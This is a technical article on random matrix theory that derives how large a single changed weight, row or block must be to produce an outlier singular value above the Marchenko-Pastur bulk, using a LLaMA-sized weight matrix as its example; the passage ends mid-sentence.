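# How large a single weight or row must be to show up in the singular values of a noisy matrix

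## A weight matrix as noise plus a small change

Random matrix theory is the study of large matrices of random numbers. Although the individual entries are unpredictable, the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, fill a band whose two ends follow from a short formula. Statisticians use this band to detect signal, since a singular value well outside it suggests that the matrix contains something besides noise. Researchers now apply the same test to neural networks, whose layers multiply their inputs by large matrices of learned numbers called weights.

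Some changes to a matrix are too small to show up this way. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, the shape of the feed-forward matrices in Meta's LLaMA-7B language model. Suppose its roughly 45 million weights are independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and someone then enlarges one of them. That weight produces a singular value outside the band only if it exceeds about 82σ, which is σ times the fourth root of 4,096 × 11,008. The largest of 45 million normal random numbers is typically near 5.6σ, so a weight can be ten times as large as any other and still not produce a singular value outside the band. This matters in practice because some language models contain "super weights", single weights whose removal badly damages the model.

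### Singular values and the bulk

Let W have n rows and m columns, with n no larger than m. (If it is the other way round, transpose the matrix; the singular values stay the same.) The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of n simple pieces:

$$W = s_1 a_1 b_1^\top + s_2 a_2 b_2^\top + \dots + s_n a_n b_n^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_n \ge 0.$$

The numbers $s_i$ are the singular values. The left singular vectors $a_i$ have n coordinates and the right singular vectors $b_i$ have m. All of them have length one, and the vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying $b_1$ by W gives $s_1 a_1$, which has length $s_1$, and W stretches no unit vector to a greater length.

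The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries. For pure noise that sum is about $nm\sigma^2$, shared among n singular values, so a typical one is near $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, or 105σ in the example. How they scatter around that figure is the content of the Marchenko-Pastur law, which dates from 1967. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations*, state it for entries of variance 1/m. In the units of W, their density becomes

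$$f(s) = \frac{\sqrt{(s_+^2 - s^2)(s^2 - s_-^2)}}{\pi n \sigma^2 s}, \qquad s_\pm = \sigma(\sqrt{m} \pm \sqrt{n}),$$

for s between $s_-$ and $s_+$, and zero elsewhere. The band is the bulk, and its upper end $s_+$ is the bulk edge. In the example the square roots are 64 and 104.9, so the bulk runs from about 41σ to about 169σ.

A band with a definite end may seem odd, since a normal random number has no upper limit. Pick a unit vector x with n coordinates and a unit vector y with m. If W is pure normal noise, $x^\top W y$ is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the two directions are, and the largest singular value is the largest such number over all choices of x and y. The number of appreciably different choices grows exponentially with n + m, so somewhere among them an extraordinary value must occur. But the probability that any given one exceeds t falls roughly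 as $\exp(-t^2/2\sigma^2)$. At t = 169σ the exponent is about −14,300, and raising t by one per cent multiplies the probability by a further $e^{-287}$. The supply of directions stays the same while the probability collapses, so the largest singular value stops at a nearly fixed place. (This explains why there is a ceiling. Showing that it sits exactly at √n + √m takes more work.)

*Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*, a review of the field by Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), gives a different picture, borrowed from physics, in which the eigenvalues of a random matrix are charged particles on a line. For this kind of noise, the eigenvalues are the squared singular values, up to a scale factor. The formula for their joint probability includes the distance between every pair as a factor, so two eigenvalues are rarely very close, as if the particles repelled one another. The remaining factors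 act as a potential well that pulls the particles together but keeps them away from zero. Because the particles repel one another, they spread over a finite interval instead of collecting at the bottom of the well. The edge of that interval also varies very little between random draws. In the example, the largest singular value of pure noise moves by only about 0.15σ.

### Writing a change as a spike

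The noise-plus-spike model is

$$W = X + \theta\, u v^\top,$$

where X is the noise, u and v are fixed unit vectors with n and m coordinates, and θ is a positive number. The product $uv^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is $u_i v_j$. The second term is the spike, and θ, its one non-zero singular value, is its size.

Changes to a single entry, a row, a column or a block all fit this form. Adding d to the entry in row i and column j gives θ = d, with u equal to 1 at position i, v equal to 1 at position j, and both zero elsewhere. If d is negative, θ is |d| and u changes sign. Adding a vector r to row i gives the same u, with θ equal to the length of r and v equal to r divided by that length. A column works the same way with u and v exchanged. Raising every entry of a block of p rows and q columns by d gives a u with p coordinates equal to 1/√p, a v with q coordinates equal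 to 1/√q, and θ = d√(pq). The table shows how much each entry must change for the spike to have size 100σ in the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix.

| Change | Non-zero coordinates of u | Non-zero coordinates of v | Shift of each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 1 | 1 | 100σ |
| A 10 by 10 block | 10 | 10 | 10σ |
| One column | 4,096 | 1 | 1.56σ |
| One row | 1 | 11,008 | 0.95σ |
| The whole matrix | 4,096 | 11,008 | 0.015σ |

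A unit vector is localized if a few coordinates hold most of its squared length, and delocalized if every coordinate is small. For the single entry, u and v are both localized. For the shift of the whole matrix, both are delocalized, with coordinates of about 0.016 in u and 0.0095 in v. For a changed row, u is localized, and v is delocalized as long as the change is spread along the row.

With normal noise, the distinction has no effect on the singular values. Rotating the rows and columns can turn any spike into any other of the same size without changing the distribution of the noise, so all five changes in the table are equally visible. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi note this case in a remark. Their main theorems cover much more general noise but assume that u and v are random and spread out, so a single large entry in non-normal noise needs a separate argument.

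### When a spike shows

In a large noisy matrix, a spike pushes the top singular value out of the bulk only if the spike exceeds a critical size. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) found this kind of threshold in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. They studied random samples in which a few directions vary more than the rest. When the extra variance is below a critical value, the largest eigenvalue converges to the bulk edge, and even its small random fluctuations follow the same law as in pure noise. Above the critical value, it separates from the bulk. They proved this for complex normal samples and conjectured the same threshold for real ones. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved the corresponding transition for singular values in the noise-plus-spike model, with real or complex entries.

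In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) took a 100 by 100 matrix of normal noise with σ = 0.1 and added 1.7 to one diagonal entry and 2.5 to another. The bulk edge is at 2. The two largest singular values came out near 2.29 and 2.9, which agrees with the theory. For a square matrix in these units, a spike of size θ produces an outlier at θ + 1/θ. The smaller spike is 17σ, below the edge at 20σ, but it still produced a singular value above the edge because the noise also contributes to the outlier. A spike can therefore be smaller than the bulk edge and still show up. In the 4,096 by 11,008 case, the size it needs is 82σ, about half the edge at 169σ.

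### Estimating the noise scale

All of these figures are multiples of σ, which must be estimated for a real matrix. The simplest estimate is the standard deviation of all the entries. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), a study of three pretrained language models, fits the Marchenko-Pastur law using each matrix's own variance, because some of the Llama matrices were strongly regularized (training had held their weights down).

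The large weight barely inflates this estimate. An entry of 82σ adds about 6,700σ² to a sum of squares of about 45 million σ². That raises the estimated variance by 0.015 per cent, the estimated σ by half that, and the bulk edge by about 0.01σ. In general, an entry exactly at the threshold raises the variance by a fraction 1/√(nm), which shrinks as the matrix grows. Only a far larger entry has a noticeable effect. An entry of 1,000σ raises the estimated σ by 1.1 per cent and the edge by nearly 2σ.

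Gavish and Donoho recommend the median singular value instead:

$$\hat\sigma = \frac{s_{\text{med}}}{\sqrt{m\,\mu}},$$

where μ is the median of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution of the squared singular values, in units where σ²m = 1. It depends only on the ratio n/m and has no closed formula, but it is easy to compute numerically. For a square matrix μ is about 0.653. For the example √μ is about 0.935, so the estimate is the median singular value divided by 98. Its advantage is that one spike, however large, can move the median by at most one place in the ordering of the noise singular values. With 4,096 of them spread over a band 128σ wide, one place is about 0.03σ.

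Either method works for a single changed weight near the threshold, but they give different results when a trained matrix contains many strong learned directions. The standard deviation includes those directions in the noise estimate and sets the edge too high, while the median is less affected. Both methods assume independent noise of equal variance. *ScreeNOT* (2020) extends the thresholding method to correlated noise, but needs a considerably more complicated formula.

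### Converting between papers

Many papers rescale the matrix so that the bulk edge stays fixed as the matrix grows. Others report eigenvalues of a covariance matrix instead of singular values. The main conventions are listed below, with c = n/m, which is 0.372 in the example.

| What the paper analyses | Bulk edge | In the example | To return to the units of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values, entries with standard deviation σ | σ(√n + √m) | 169σ | nothing to do |
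| Singular values, entries with variance 1/m | 1 + √c | 1.61 | multiply by σ√m |
| Eigenvalues of $WW^\top/m$ | σ²(1 + √c)² | 2.59σ² | multiply by m, then take the square root |

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use the middle row. Gavish and Donoho also use it, but their n is the longer side, so matching the formulas requires swapping the letters. Bun and colleagues use the last row with σ = 1 and write q for the ratio.

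The threshold is the quantity most easily converted wrongly. In the middle convention it is $c^{1/4}$, or 0.78, and multiplying by σ√m gives 82σ. In the covariance convention, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as σ²(1 + √c), or 1.61σ², which is the total variance along the special direction, including the noise. Subtracting σ², multiplying by m and taking the square root gives the size of the spike, again 82σ. Since 1 + √c is the bulk edge in the middle convention but the threshold in the covariance convention, a reader who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of about two.

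### Trained weights are not independent noise

Treating a trained matrix as independent noise plus a spike is an assumption. The assumption very nearly holds before training, when the weights are typically independent normal draws (*SETOL*, 2025). Training then changes all the weights together, so afterwards "noise" can only mean the part of the matrix that still looks random.

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this picture some theoretical support. It analyses a simplified model of training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, and derives a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with spikes. In one setting, the largest eigenvalue averaged 63.3 over five runs, while the edge of the initial spectrum was 4. Singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues, so the largest singular value was about four times the edge.

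Trained networks do not always fit this model. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) reports on a small image network whose first fully connected layer has a 1,000 by 3,072 weight matrix. As the batch size (the number of training examples used for each update) decreased, spikes emerged from a bulk that stayed close to Marchenko-Pastur. At still smaller batch sizes, the bulk itself developed a heavier tail, and at a batch size of 5 the matrix lost much of its rank.

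In language models, the fit depends on the type of matrix. Staats and colleagues compared BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the law and found that the attention-output matrices stayed close to it. The query matrices, which help determine which earlier words a model attends to, had many singular values above the edge. The corresponding singular vectors lined up with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, which is good evidence that these values reflect learning. Some matrices also had singular values below the lower end of the bulk, which a spike added to independent noise does not produce.

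Singular values in the bulk of a trained matrix also carry learned content. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) deleted randomly chosen singular values from below their estimate of the edge in two LLaMA models, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 6 to 13 points. They describe the split at the edge as a diagnostic proxy and do not claim that everything below it is noise. The 169σ edge is therefore most informative for matrices like the attention outputs. In a query matrix, many learned directions already lie beyond the edge, so one more singular value there is weak evidence about any single weight.

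## How large one changed entry must be

Adding θ to one entry of an n by m matrix of independent noise produces a singular value outside the bulk if

$$\theta > \sigma\,(nm)^{1/4}.$$

A smaller change leaves the largest singular value at the bulk edge. The right-hand side is called the spectral threshold, and a singular value that stays beyond the edge as the matrix grows is called an outlier. The threshold depends on the noise only through its standard deviation, and it is the same whichever entry is changed. The derivation shows why, using some linear algebra and one observation about long rows of independent numbers.

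### From singular vectors to a determinant

Let the changed entry sit in row i and column j, so that

$$W = X + \theta\, e_i f_j^\top,$$

where $e_i$ and $f_j$ are the coordinate vectors with their single 1 at positions i and j. Suppose W has a singular value z larger than every singular value of X, with left singular vector a and right singular vector b. Write α for coordinate i of a, and β for coordinate j of b. The defining equations Wb = za and $W^\top a = zb$ become

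$$Xb + \theta\beta\, e_i = z a, \qquad X^\top a + \theta\alpha\, f_j = z b.$$

The vectors a and b are long, but the change acts only through the two numbers α and β, so the aim is to eliminate everything else. Multiplying the first equation by z and substituting the second for zb gives

$$(z^2 I - XX^\top)\, a = \theta\beta z\, e_i + \theta\alpha\, X f_j.$$

Since z is not a singular value of X, the matrix on the left has an inverse. An inverse of this kind, of a number times the identity minus a matrix, is called a resolvent. The argument needs two of them:

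$$G = (z^2 I - XX^\top)^{-1}, \qquad H = (z^2 I - X^\top X)^{-1}.$$

Applying G to both sides and reading off coordinate i gives one equation for α and β. The same steps for b give another:

$$\alpha = \theta\beta\, z G_{ii} + \theta\alpha\, k, \qquad \beta = \theta\alpha\, z H_{jj} + \theta\beta\, k, \qquad k = (GX)_{ij}.$$

If α and β were both zero, a would be zero too, which is impossible for a unit vector. So the two equations must have a non-zero solution, and that happens only if their determinant vanishes:

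$$\det\begin{pmatrix} zG_{ii} & k - 1/\theta \\ k - 1/\theta & zH_{jj} \end{pmatrix} = 0.$$

This is the determinant condition of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, applied to a single entry. They state it for r spikes at once, with a 2r by 2r matrix. The condition is exact, and we have not yet assumed anything about the matrix X.

The corner term k is where the noise happens to connect row i with column j. For independent noise it is a small random number of either sign. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, with θ at twice the threshold, k is typically about 0.6 per cent of 1/θ, which has the same effect as moving θ by about one σ. It becomes negligible as the matrix grows, and without it the condition is

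$$z^2\, G_{ii} H_{jj} = \frac{1}{\theta^2}.$$

### The limits of the two resolvent entries

A diagonal entry of a resolvent is a weighted average. If the noise has singular values $t_1, \dots, t_n$, then

$$G_{ii} = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \frac{w_l}{z^2 - t_l^2},$$

where the weight $w_l$ is the squared coordinate i of the l-th left singular vector of X. The weights add up to one. If the singular vectors of the noise do not favour any coordinate, each weight is around 1/n, and $G_{ii}$ is close to the plain average, which we can call g. In the same way $H_{jj}$ is close to an average h over the m eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, of which m − n are zero.

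To find g, single out row i of the noise and call it x. A standard identity, Schur's complement formula, gives

$$\frac{1}{G_{ii}} = z^2\left(1 - x H' x^\top\right),$$

where H′ is H computed with row i set to zero. The row x is independent of H′. In the product $xH'x^\top$, the squares of the entries of x multiply the diagonal entries of H′, and each square averages σ². The cross terms average to zero. With thousands of terms the total is therefore close to σ² times the sum of the diagonal of H′, and removing one row barely changes that sum, so the total is close to σ²mh.

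This is the step at which the position drops out. Every row of the noise is a list of m independent numbers with the same variance, so every row gives the same answer. The same argument for the columns completes a pair of equations:

$$z^2 g\,(1 - \sigma^2 m h) = 1, \qquad z^2 h\,(1 - \sigma^2 n g) = 1.$$

### The threshold and the location of the outlier

Let P stand for z²gh, the quantity that has to equal 1/θ². Multiplying out the two equations gives z²g = 1 + σ²mP and z²h = 1 + σ²nP, and the product of these is

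$$z^2 P = (1 + \sigma^2 m P)(1 + \sigma^2 n P).$$

Setting P = 1/θ² gives the location of the outlier:

$$z^2 = \frac{(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 n)(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 m)}{\theta^2} = \theta^2 + \sigma^2(n+m) + \frac{\sigma^4 nm}{\theta^2}.$$

The factors in the numerator are the expected squared lengths of the column and row that contain the changed entry. Column j consists of n noise entries plus the change, so its expected squared length is θ² + σ²n. For row i, which has m noise entries, it is θ² + σ²m. The squared outlier is the product of the two, divided by θ².

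Only a large enough θ gives an outlier. P is the product of zg and zh, each of which is an average of terms of the form z/(z² − t²). These terms shrink as z moves away from the bulk, so P is largest at the edge. For a given z, the equation above is quadratic in P, and the product of its two roots is 1/(σ⁴nm). At the edge the two roots are equal, so each is 1/(σ²√(nm)). For a singular value to lie beyond the edge, P = 1/θ² must be smaller than this, so θ must exceed σ(nm)^{1/4}.

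The formula for z² is smallest when θ is exactly at the threshold, where it equals σ²(√n + √m)², the square of the bulk edge. For smaller θ its value rises again, but the formula doesn't apply there because it describes the wrong root of the quadratic. It is easy to write code that uses it there by mistake. In the example, changes of 41σ and 164σ both give z = 209σ, but only the 164σ change produces a singular value there.

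A threshold exists because the noise has few singular values near its edge. Their density falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge, which keeps the averages zg and zh finite. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi contrast this with noise that is a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. The averages then grow without limit as z approaches 1, so a spike of any size θ gives an outlier, at (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2. More generally, they find that if the density near the edge behaves like a power of the distance, the threshold is positive exactly when that power is positive.

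In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix the threshold is 81.94σ to two decimal places. At twice that size θ is 163.9σ, and in units of σ² the three terms are

$$z^2 = 26{,}859 + 15{,}104 + 1{,}679 = 43{,}642,$$

so the outlier lies at 208.9σ, against an edge of 168.9σ. Most of the difference between 209σ and the size of the change comes from the middle term, the noise in the changed row and column.

The formula also works backwards. Given an outlier at s, the size of the change that produced it is

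$$\theta^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(q + \sqrt{q^2 - 4\sigma^4 nm}\right), \qquad q = s^2 - \sigma^2(n+m).$$

Putting in s = 208.9σ returns 163.9σ, as it should.

### How closely the singular vectors match the changed entry

An outlier singular value shows that W contains a spike, and the corresponding singular vectors are used to locate it. The overlap is the squared inner product between a singular vector of the spike and the corresponding singular vector of W. For a single changed entry, the two overlaps are α² and β², the fractions of the squared lengths of a and b at coordinates i and j, respectively.

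They follow quickly from the location formula. As θ grows, the outlier moves at the rate αβ, because $z = a^\top W b$ and the small changes in a and b themselves have no first-order effect. Differentiating the formula for z² gives

$$\alpha\beta = \frac{\theta^4 - \sigma^4 nm}{\theta^3 z}.$$

The first equation for α, with k dropped, gives the ratio α/β = θzg = (θ² + σ²m)/(θz). Multiplying the product by the ratio gives α², and dividing gives β²:

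$$\alpha^2 = \frac{\theta^4 - \sigma^4 nm}{\theta^2(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 n)}, \qquad \beta^2 = \frac{\theta^4 - \sigma^4 nm}{\theta^2(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 m)}.$$

Taking limits and slopes in this order is valid because the largest singular value is a convex function of θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive the same limits with a longer argument, using the requirement that the singular vectors have length one.

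It helps to split the left overlap into two factors:

$$\alpha^2 = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^4 nm}{\theta^4}\right)\cdot\frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2 + \sigma^2 n}.$$

The second factor is the share of column j's squared length that comes from the change. For β², the first factor is the same, and the second is the share of row i's squared length that comes from the change. In a matrix with more columns than rows, a row contains more noise than a column, so the right singular vector is always less accurate than the left.

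At twice the threshold the first factor is 15/16. The overlaps in the example come to 0.813 on the left and 0.665 on the right. That is plenty for locating the entry. Coordinate i of the left singular vector is about 0.90, while the remaining 4,095 coordinates share 19 per cent of the squared length and have a typical size of 0.007. Nearer the threshold the picture is less clear:

| θ as a multiple of the threshold | θ | Outlier (edge at 168.9σ) | Left overlap | Right overlap |
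|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 90.1σ | 169.6σ | 0.211 | 0.135 |
| 1.25 | 102.4σ | 172.9σ | 0.425 | 0.288 |
| 1.5 | 122.9σ | 182.2σ | 0.631 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 163.9σ | 208.9σ | 0.813 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 245.8σ | 276.2σ | 0.925 | 0.835 |

The singular vectors respond faster than the singular value. When the change is ten per cent above the threshold, the outlier is less than one σ past the edge, but the changed row accounts for a fifth of the left singular vector's squared length.

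Both overlaps grow continuously from zero at the threshold. This continuity also depends on the shape of the bulk near its edge. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026), which treats symmetric matrices, describes noise for which the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold. (BBP stands for Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.) The jump occurs when the average that corresponds to g has a finite slope at the edge. The slope is infinite at the square-root edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law, so the overlaps don't jump.

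### Other matrix sizes

The threshold depends on the number of entries, not the matrix's shape. A square matrix with 45 million entries also has a threshold of 82σ, although its edge is at 164σ. For square matrices, the location formula simplifies to θ + σ²n/θ, which underlies Gavish and Donoho's 100 by 100 demonstration.

| Matrix | Threshold | Bulk edge | Outlier at twice the threshold | Left and right overlap there |
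|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 | 10σ | 20σ | 25σ | 0.750, 0.750 |
| 1,000 by 3,072 | 41.9σ | 87.0σ | 107.3σ | 0.820, 0.652 |
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 64σ | 128σ | 160σ | 0.750, 0.750 |
| 4,096 by 11,008 | 81.9σ | 168.9σ | 208.9σ | 0.813, 0.665 |
| 8,192 by 28,672 | 123.8σ | 259.8σ | 319.4σ | 0.827, 0.639 |

The threshold is half the edge for a square matrix and a smaller fraction for any other shape. Doubling both dimensions raises it by a factor of √2. The largest entry of pure normal noise grows much more slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of entries. So as matrices grow, there is a wider range of weights that are far too large to be noise but too small to produce an outlier.

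### Perturbing one matrix element directly

Physicists obtained the single-entry threshold in 2006, six years before the general theorem for singular values. In *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters studied how one unusually large entry affects the largest eigenvalue by perturbing a single entry and solving for the result.

They started with a symmetric N by N matrix whose entries have variance 1/N. Its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2, with a density shaped like a semicircle. They added S to the entry in row p and column q, and to its mirror image, and looked for an eigenvector with one large value y at both positions p and q and values of order 1/√N everywhere else. Row p of the eigenvalue equation then reads

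$$S y + (\text{noise in row } p \text{ times the other coordinates}) = \lambda y.$$

The noise carries a little of the large value y into all the other coordinates, and the same noise entries carry a little of it back. Biroli and colleagues assumed that this feedback equals Ky for some constant K, which makes the eigenvalue λ = S + K. They then solved the remaining rows for the small coordinates and put the solution back into row p. The result is consistent only if K is the average of 1/(λ − η) over the noise eigenvalues η. For the semicircle, this average satisfies K + 1/K = λ and is never larger than 1. Combining this with λ = S + K gives K = 1/S. Since K is at most 1, S must be at least 1, and the eigenvalue is then S + 1/S.

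The eigenvector has a squared coordinate of ½(1 − 1/S²) at each of the two positions. At S = 2, the two positions together account for 75 per cent of the squared length, the same as the overlap for square matrices at twice the threshold. As S falls towards 1, the eigenvector spreads out over all the coordinates.

For the rectangular case they considered N time series of length T, such as daily stock returns, with unit variance and one exceptional value S. They report that the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix leaves the bulk when S exceeds (NT)^{1/4}, and that it then equals

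$$\lambda_{\max} = \left(\frac{N}{T} + \frac{S^2}{T}\right)\left(1 + \frac{T}{S^2}\right).$$

We can compare this with the determinant result by setting N = n, T = m, σ = 1 and S = θ. The right-hand side becomes (θ² + n)(θ² + m)/(mθ²), which is z²/m, as expected, because the covariance matrix is $WW^\top$ divided by m. With S = 163.9, it equals 3.965. Multiplying by m = 11,008 and taking the square root gives 208.9 again. The thresholds are also identical.

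In the time-series problem, the exceptional value replaces a noise entry, whereas here θ is added to one. In the limit this makes no difference, because the two versions differ by about one σ in an entry of at least 82σ. The absolute value of a large weight in a trained network can therefore serve as θ, even though one cannot measure the noise value that the weight would otherwise have had.

This argument is heuristic, since it guesses the form of the eigenvector and then checks that the guess is consistent. But it starts from a single entry and does not need the noise to be normal. Biroli and colleagues note that two other methods, which do in principle need special noise, give the same answer for large N. They also tested the symmetric formulas on simulated matrices of size 1,000 and 2,000, whose large entries arose naturally from a heavy-tailed distribution. The largest eigenvalue and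 the localization of its eigenvector both depended on the largest entry as predicted.

### Why localization does not matter

For normal noise, the rotation argument is enough. Other noise lacks that symmetry, and there Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi rely on the spike being random. A random direction u mixes all the coordinates, so $u^\top G u$ is close to the average g whatever the noise looks like. But when u is $e_i$, the expression is just the entry $G_{ii}$, with no averaging to bring it close to g.

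Some condition on the spike or the noise is necessary. A diagonal noise matrix could have the same singular values as before, between 41σ and 169σ. Adding θ to one of its diagonal entries would raise one singular value by exactly θ and leave the others unchanged. Adding 50σ to an entry of 168σ would give a singular value of 218σ, far outside the bulk, but adding 120σ to an entry of 41σ would give only 161σ, which is still inside. The outcome depends on which entry is changed because each singular vector of this matrix has only one nonzero coordinate.

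Bloemendal, Erdős and colleagues (2013) proved in *Isotropic Local Laws for Sample Covariance and Generalized Wigner Matrices* that the diagonal entries of the resolvent G are all simultaneously close to one common value, and that the off-diagonal entries are close to zero. They assume the matrix entries are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and bounded moments of every order, but not that they are normally distributed. They also showed that $u^\top G u$ approaches the same common value for every fixed unit vector u, so a changed block or a change spread over the whole matrix has the same threshold as a single changed entry.

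A single entry is the easier case because the matrix entries are independent in the coordinate directions, so the argument about long rows applies directly. In any other direction, a rotation destroys that independence (unless the noise is normal), and the proof takes considerably more work.

If the noise is stronger in some rows than in others, the threshold for a changed entry can also depend on its position. This is because the resolvent then approaches a fixed matrix that is generally not a multiple of the identity, as *Anisotropic local laws for random matrices* (2014) shows.

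### Theorems for a fixed entry in non-normal noise

Capitaine, Donati-Martin and Féral (2009) proved the threshold for symmetric matrices and any fixed change of finite rank in *The largest eigenvalues of finite rank deformation of large Wigner matrices*. In the units of W, a change of size θ to a symmetric N by N matrix gives an outlier at θ + σ²N/θ once θ exceeds σ√N. This limit depends on the noise only through its variance. Their proof assumes that the noise entries have a distribution symmetric about zero and satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which makes all moments finite, though they expected four moments to be enough. The result covers both the most localized change, θ added to one diagonal entry, and the most spread out, θ/N added to every entry. Both send the largest eigenvalue to the same limit, and only the random scatter around it differs.

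Weight matrices are rectangular, and *High dimensional deformed rectangular matrices with applications in matrix denoising* (Ding, 2017) has the most useful result for them. The spike can be any fixed matrix of low rank, and the noise entries are independent and identically distributed with all moments finite. Ding proved formulas for the threshold, the outlier location and both overlaps, and bounded how far a finite matrix can deviate from them. Well below the threshold, the overlaps are at most of the order of one over the dimension, so the top singular vectors contain essentially no information about the changed entry.

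Ding illustrates the bounds by simulating sparse spikes in dimensions from 200 to 2,000, with 1,000 repetitions at each size. The errors shrank at the predicted rate. The simulations used normal noise, in which a sparse spike behaves exactly like a spread-out one. They therefore support the error rates, but only the proof supports the claim that localization makes no difference with other kinds of noise.

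Bao, Ding and Wang (2018), in *Singular vector and singular subspace distribution for the matrix denoising model*, take the single entry as an example, with u and v both coordinate vectors. The right overlap has the same limit as for any other spike, but its scatter around that limit depends on the distribution of the one noise value at the changed position. This makes sense because that value adds directly to θ.

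Capitaine (2013), in *Exact separation phenomenon for the eigenvalues of large Information-Plus-Noise type matrices*, places the spikes on the diagonal of a rectangular matrix and allows noise that is not normal. The theorem requires the fixed part of the matrix to have a substantial spectrum in addition to the spikes, so it does not cover a single changed entry in otherwise pure noise. Setting that spectrum to zero in Capitaine's formula anyway gives (θ² + σ²n)(θ² + σ²m)/θ² again, with the same threshold, but this checks consistency and does not prove the result. The proofs for a single entry in a rectangular matrix are by Ding and by Bao and colleagues, and both assume that all moments of the noise are finite. This excludes heavy-tailed noise, which can produce entries above the threshold by itself.

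## Outlier rows, columns and small blocks

A change to a whole row follows the same rule as a change to one entry, with the length of the change in place of its size. A vector r added to row i of the noise is a spike of size θ = |r|, with v = r/|r|, and it produces an outlier if

$$|r|^2 > \sigma^2\sqrt{nm}.$$

The derivation for a single entry also works for a row if $v^\top H v$ replaces the resolvent entry $H_{jj}$. By the theorem of Bloemendal and colleagues, both have the same limit if all moments of the noise are finite. The threshold therefore depends only on the length of r, not on how the changes are spread along the row. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the threshold for $\|r\|^2$ is 6,715σ². Raising one weight by 82σ reaches it, as does raising 100 weights in the same row by 8.2σ each or 10,000 by 0.82σ each. In the last case, each change is smaller than the typical noise in its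 entry.

### From the length of the change to the length of the row

In a finished matrix one sees the row and not the change. But the noise and the change are independent, so on average their squared lengths add up, and the changed row has an expected squared length of mσ² + |r|². Its excess squared norm, the squared length minus what the noise alone would give, is an estimate of θ². For an outlier, the row's total must exceed

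$$\sigma^2(m + \sqrt{nm}) = m\sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{n/m}\right).$$

In the example this is 17,723σ², or 1.61 times the typical 11,008σ². A column needs the same excess of 6,715σ², but its noise contributes only 4,096σ², so its total must reach 1 + √(m/n) = 2.64 times the typical value for a column.

If every entry in the row shifts by d, then θ = d√m and the condition becomes d > σ(n/m)^{1/4}. For a column, the condition is d > σ(m/n)^{1/4}. A row in which half the entries go up by d and half go down by d has the same θ, because the signs of the shifts don't matter.

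| Matrix | Row factor | Column factor | Shift along a row | Shift along a column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by 3,072 | 1.57 | 2.75 | 0.76σ | 1.32σ |
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 2 | 2 | 1σ | 1σ |
| 4,096 by 11,008 | 1.61 | 2.64 | 0.78σ | 1.28σ |
| 8,192 by 28,672 | 1.53 | 2.87 | 0.73σ | 1.37σ |

The excess is easy to measure accurately. With normal noise, the squared length of an unchanged row varies by about 148σ² from draw to draw. At the threshold, the chance correlation between the change and the noise adds a further variation of about 164σ². Together they give an error of about 220σ², which is 3 per cent of the 6,715σ² excess. A one per cent error in the estimate of σ has about the same effect, because it shifts mσ² by 220σ².

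A matrix always stretches some unit vector by at least the length of its longest row, so a row longer than the bulk edge produces a singular value outside the bulk. A much shorter row is enough, since at the threshold factor of 1.61 the row is only 133σ long and the edge is at 169σ. The other rows make up the difference, because the singular vector that picks out the long row also collects small contributions from all of them, as it does for a single large entry.

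Writing R for the row's squared length and putting θ² = R − σ²m into the location formula gives

$$z^2 = R + \frac{\sigma^2 n R}{R - \sigma^2 m}.$$

A row with twice the squared length of a typical row has R = 22,016σ², and the formula puts its outlier at 173.8σ, about 5σ past the edge. A column with twice the squared length of a typical column has an excess of only 4,096σ² and produces no outlier.

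The outlier singular value is the same whether the excess is in one weight or spread over thousands, but its singular vectors differ. In the doubled row, the left singular vector has 46 per cent of its squared length on coordinate i in both cases, and the right singular vector has 31 per cent of its squared length along v. If the excess is a single weight, that 31 per cent falls on one coordinate, whose value is 0.56. If the excess is a constant shift along the row, the 31 per cent is spread over 11,008 coordinates, contributing about 0.005 to each, so none stands out. For a changed column, the left singular vector spreads out instead.

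### A row whose noise is larger

A row can also be too long because its entries vary more than those in other rows, even without a fixed shift. Suppose the entries in row i have variance ασ², with α > 1, and all other entries have variance σ².

It is tempting to compute the size of the change directly. Multiplying a noise row x by √α is the same as adding (√α − 1)x to it. At α = 1.61 this added vector is about 28σ long, far below 82σ, which suggests that nothing should happen. But the spike theorems require the change to be independent of the noise, and this one points exactly along it. For normal noise there is a better decomposition. A normal number with variance ασ² has the same distribution as the sum of two independent normal numbers, one with variance σ² and one with variance (α − 1)σ². The first makes an ordinary noise row. The second makes an independent vector r, whose squared length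 is close to (α − 1)mσ². The threshold for r is then

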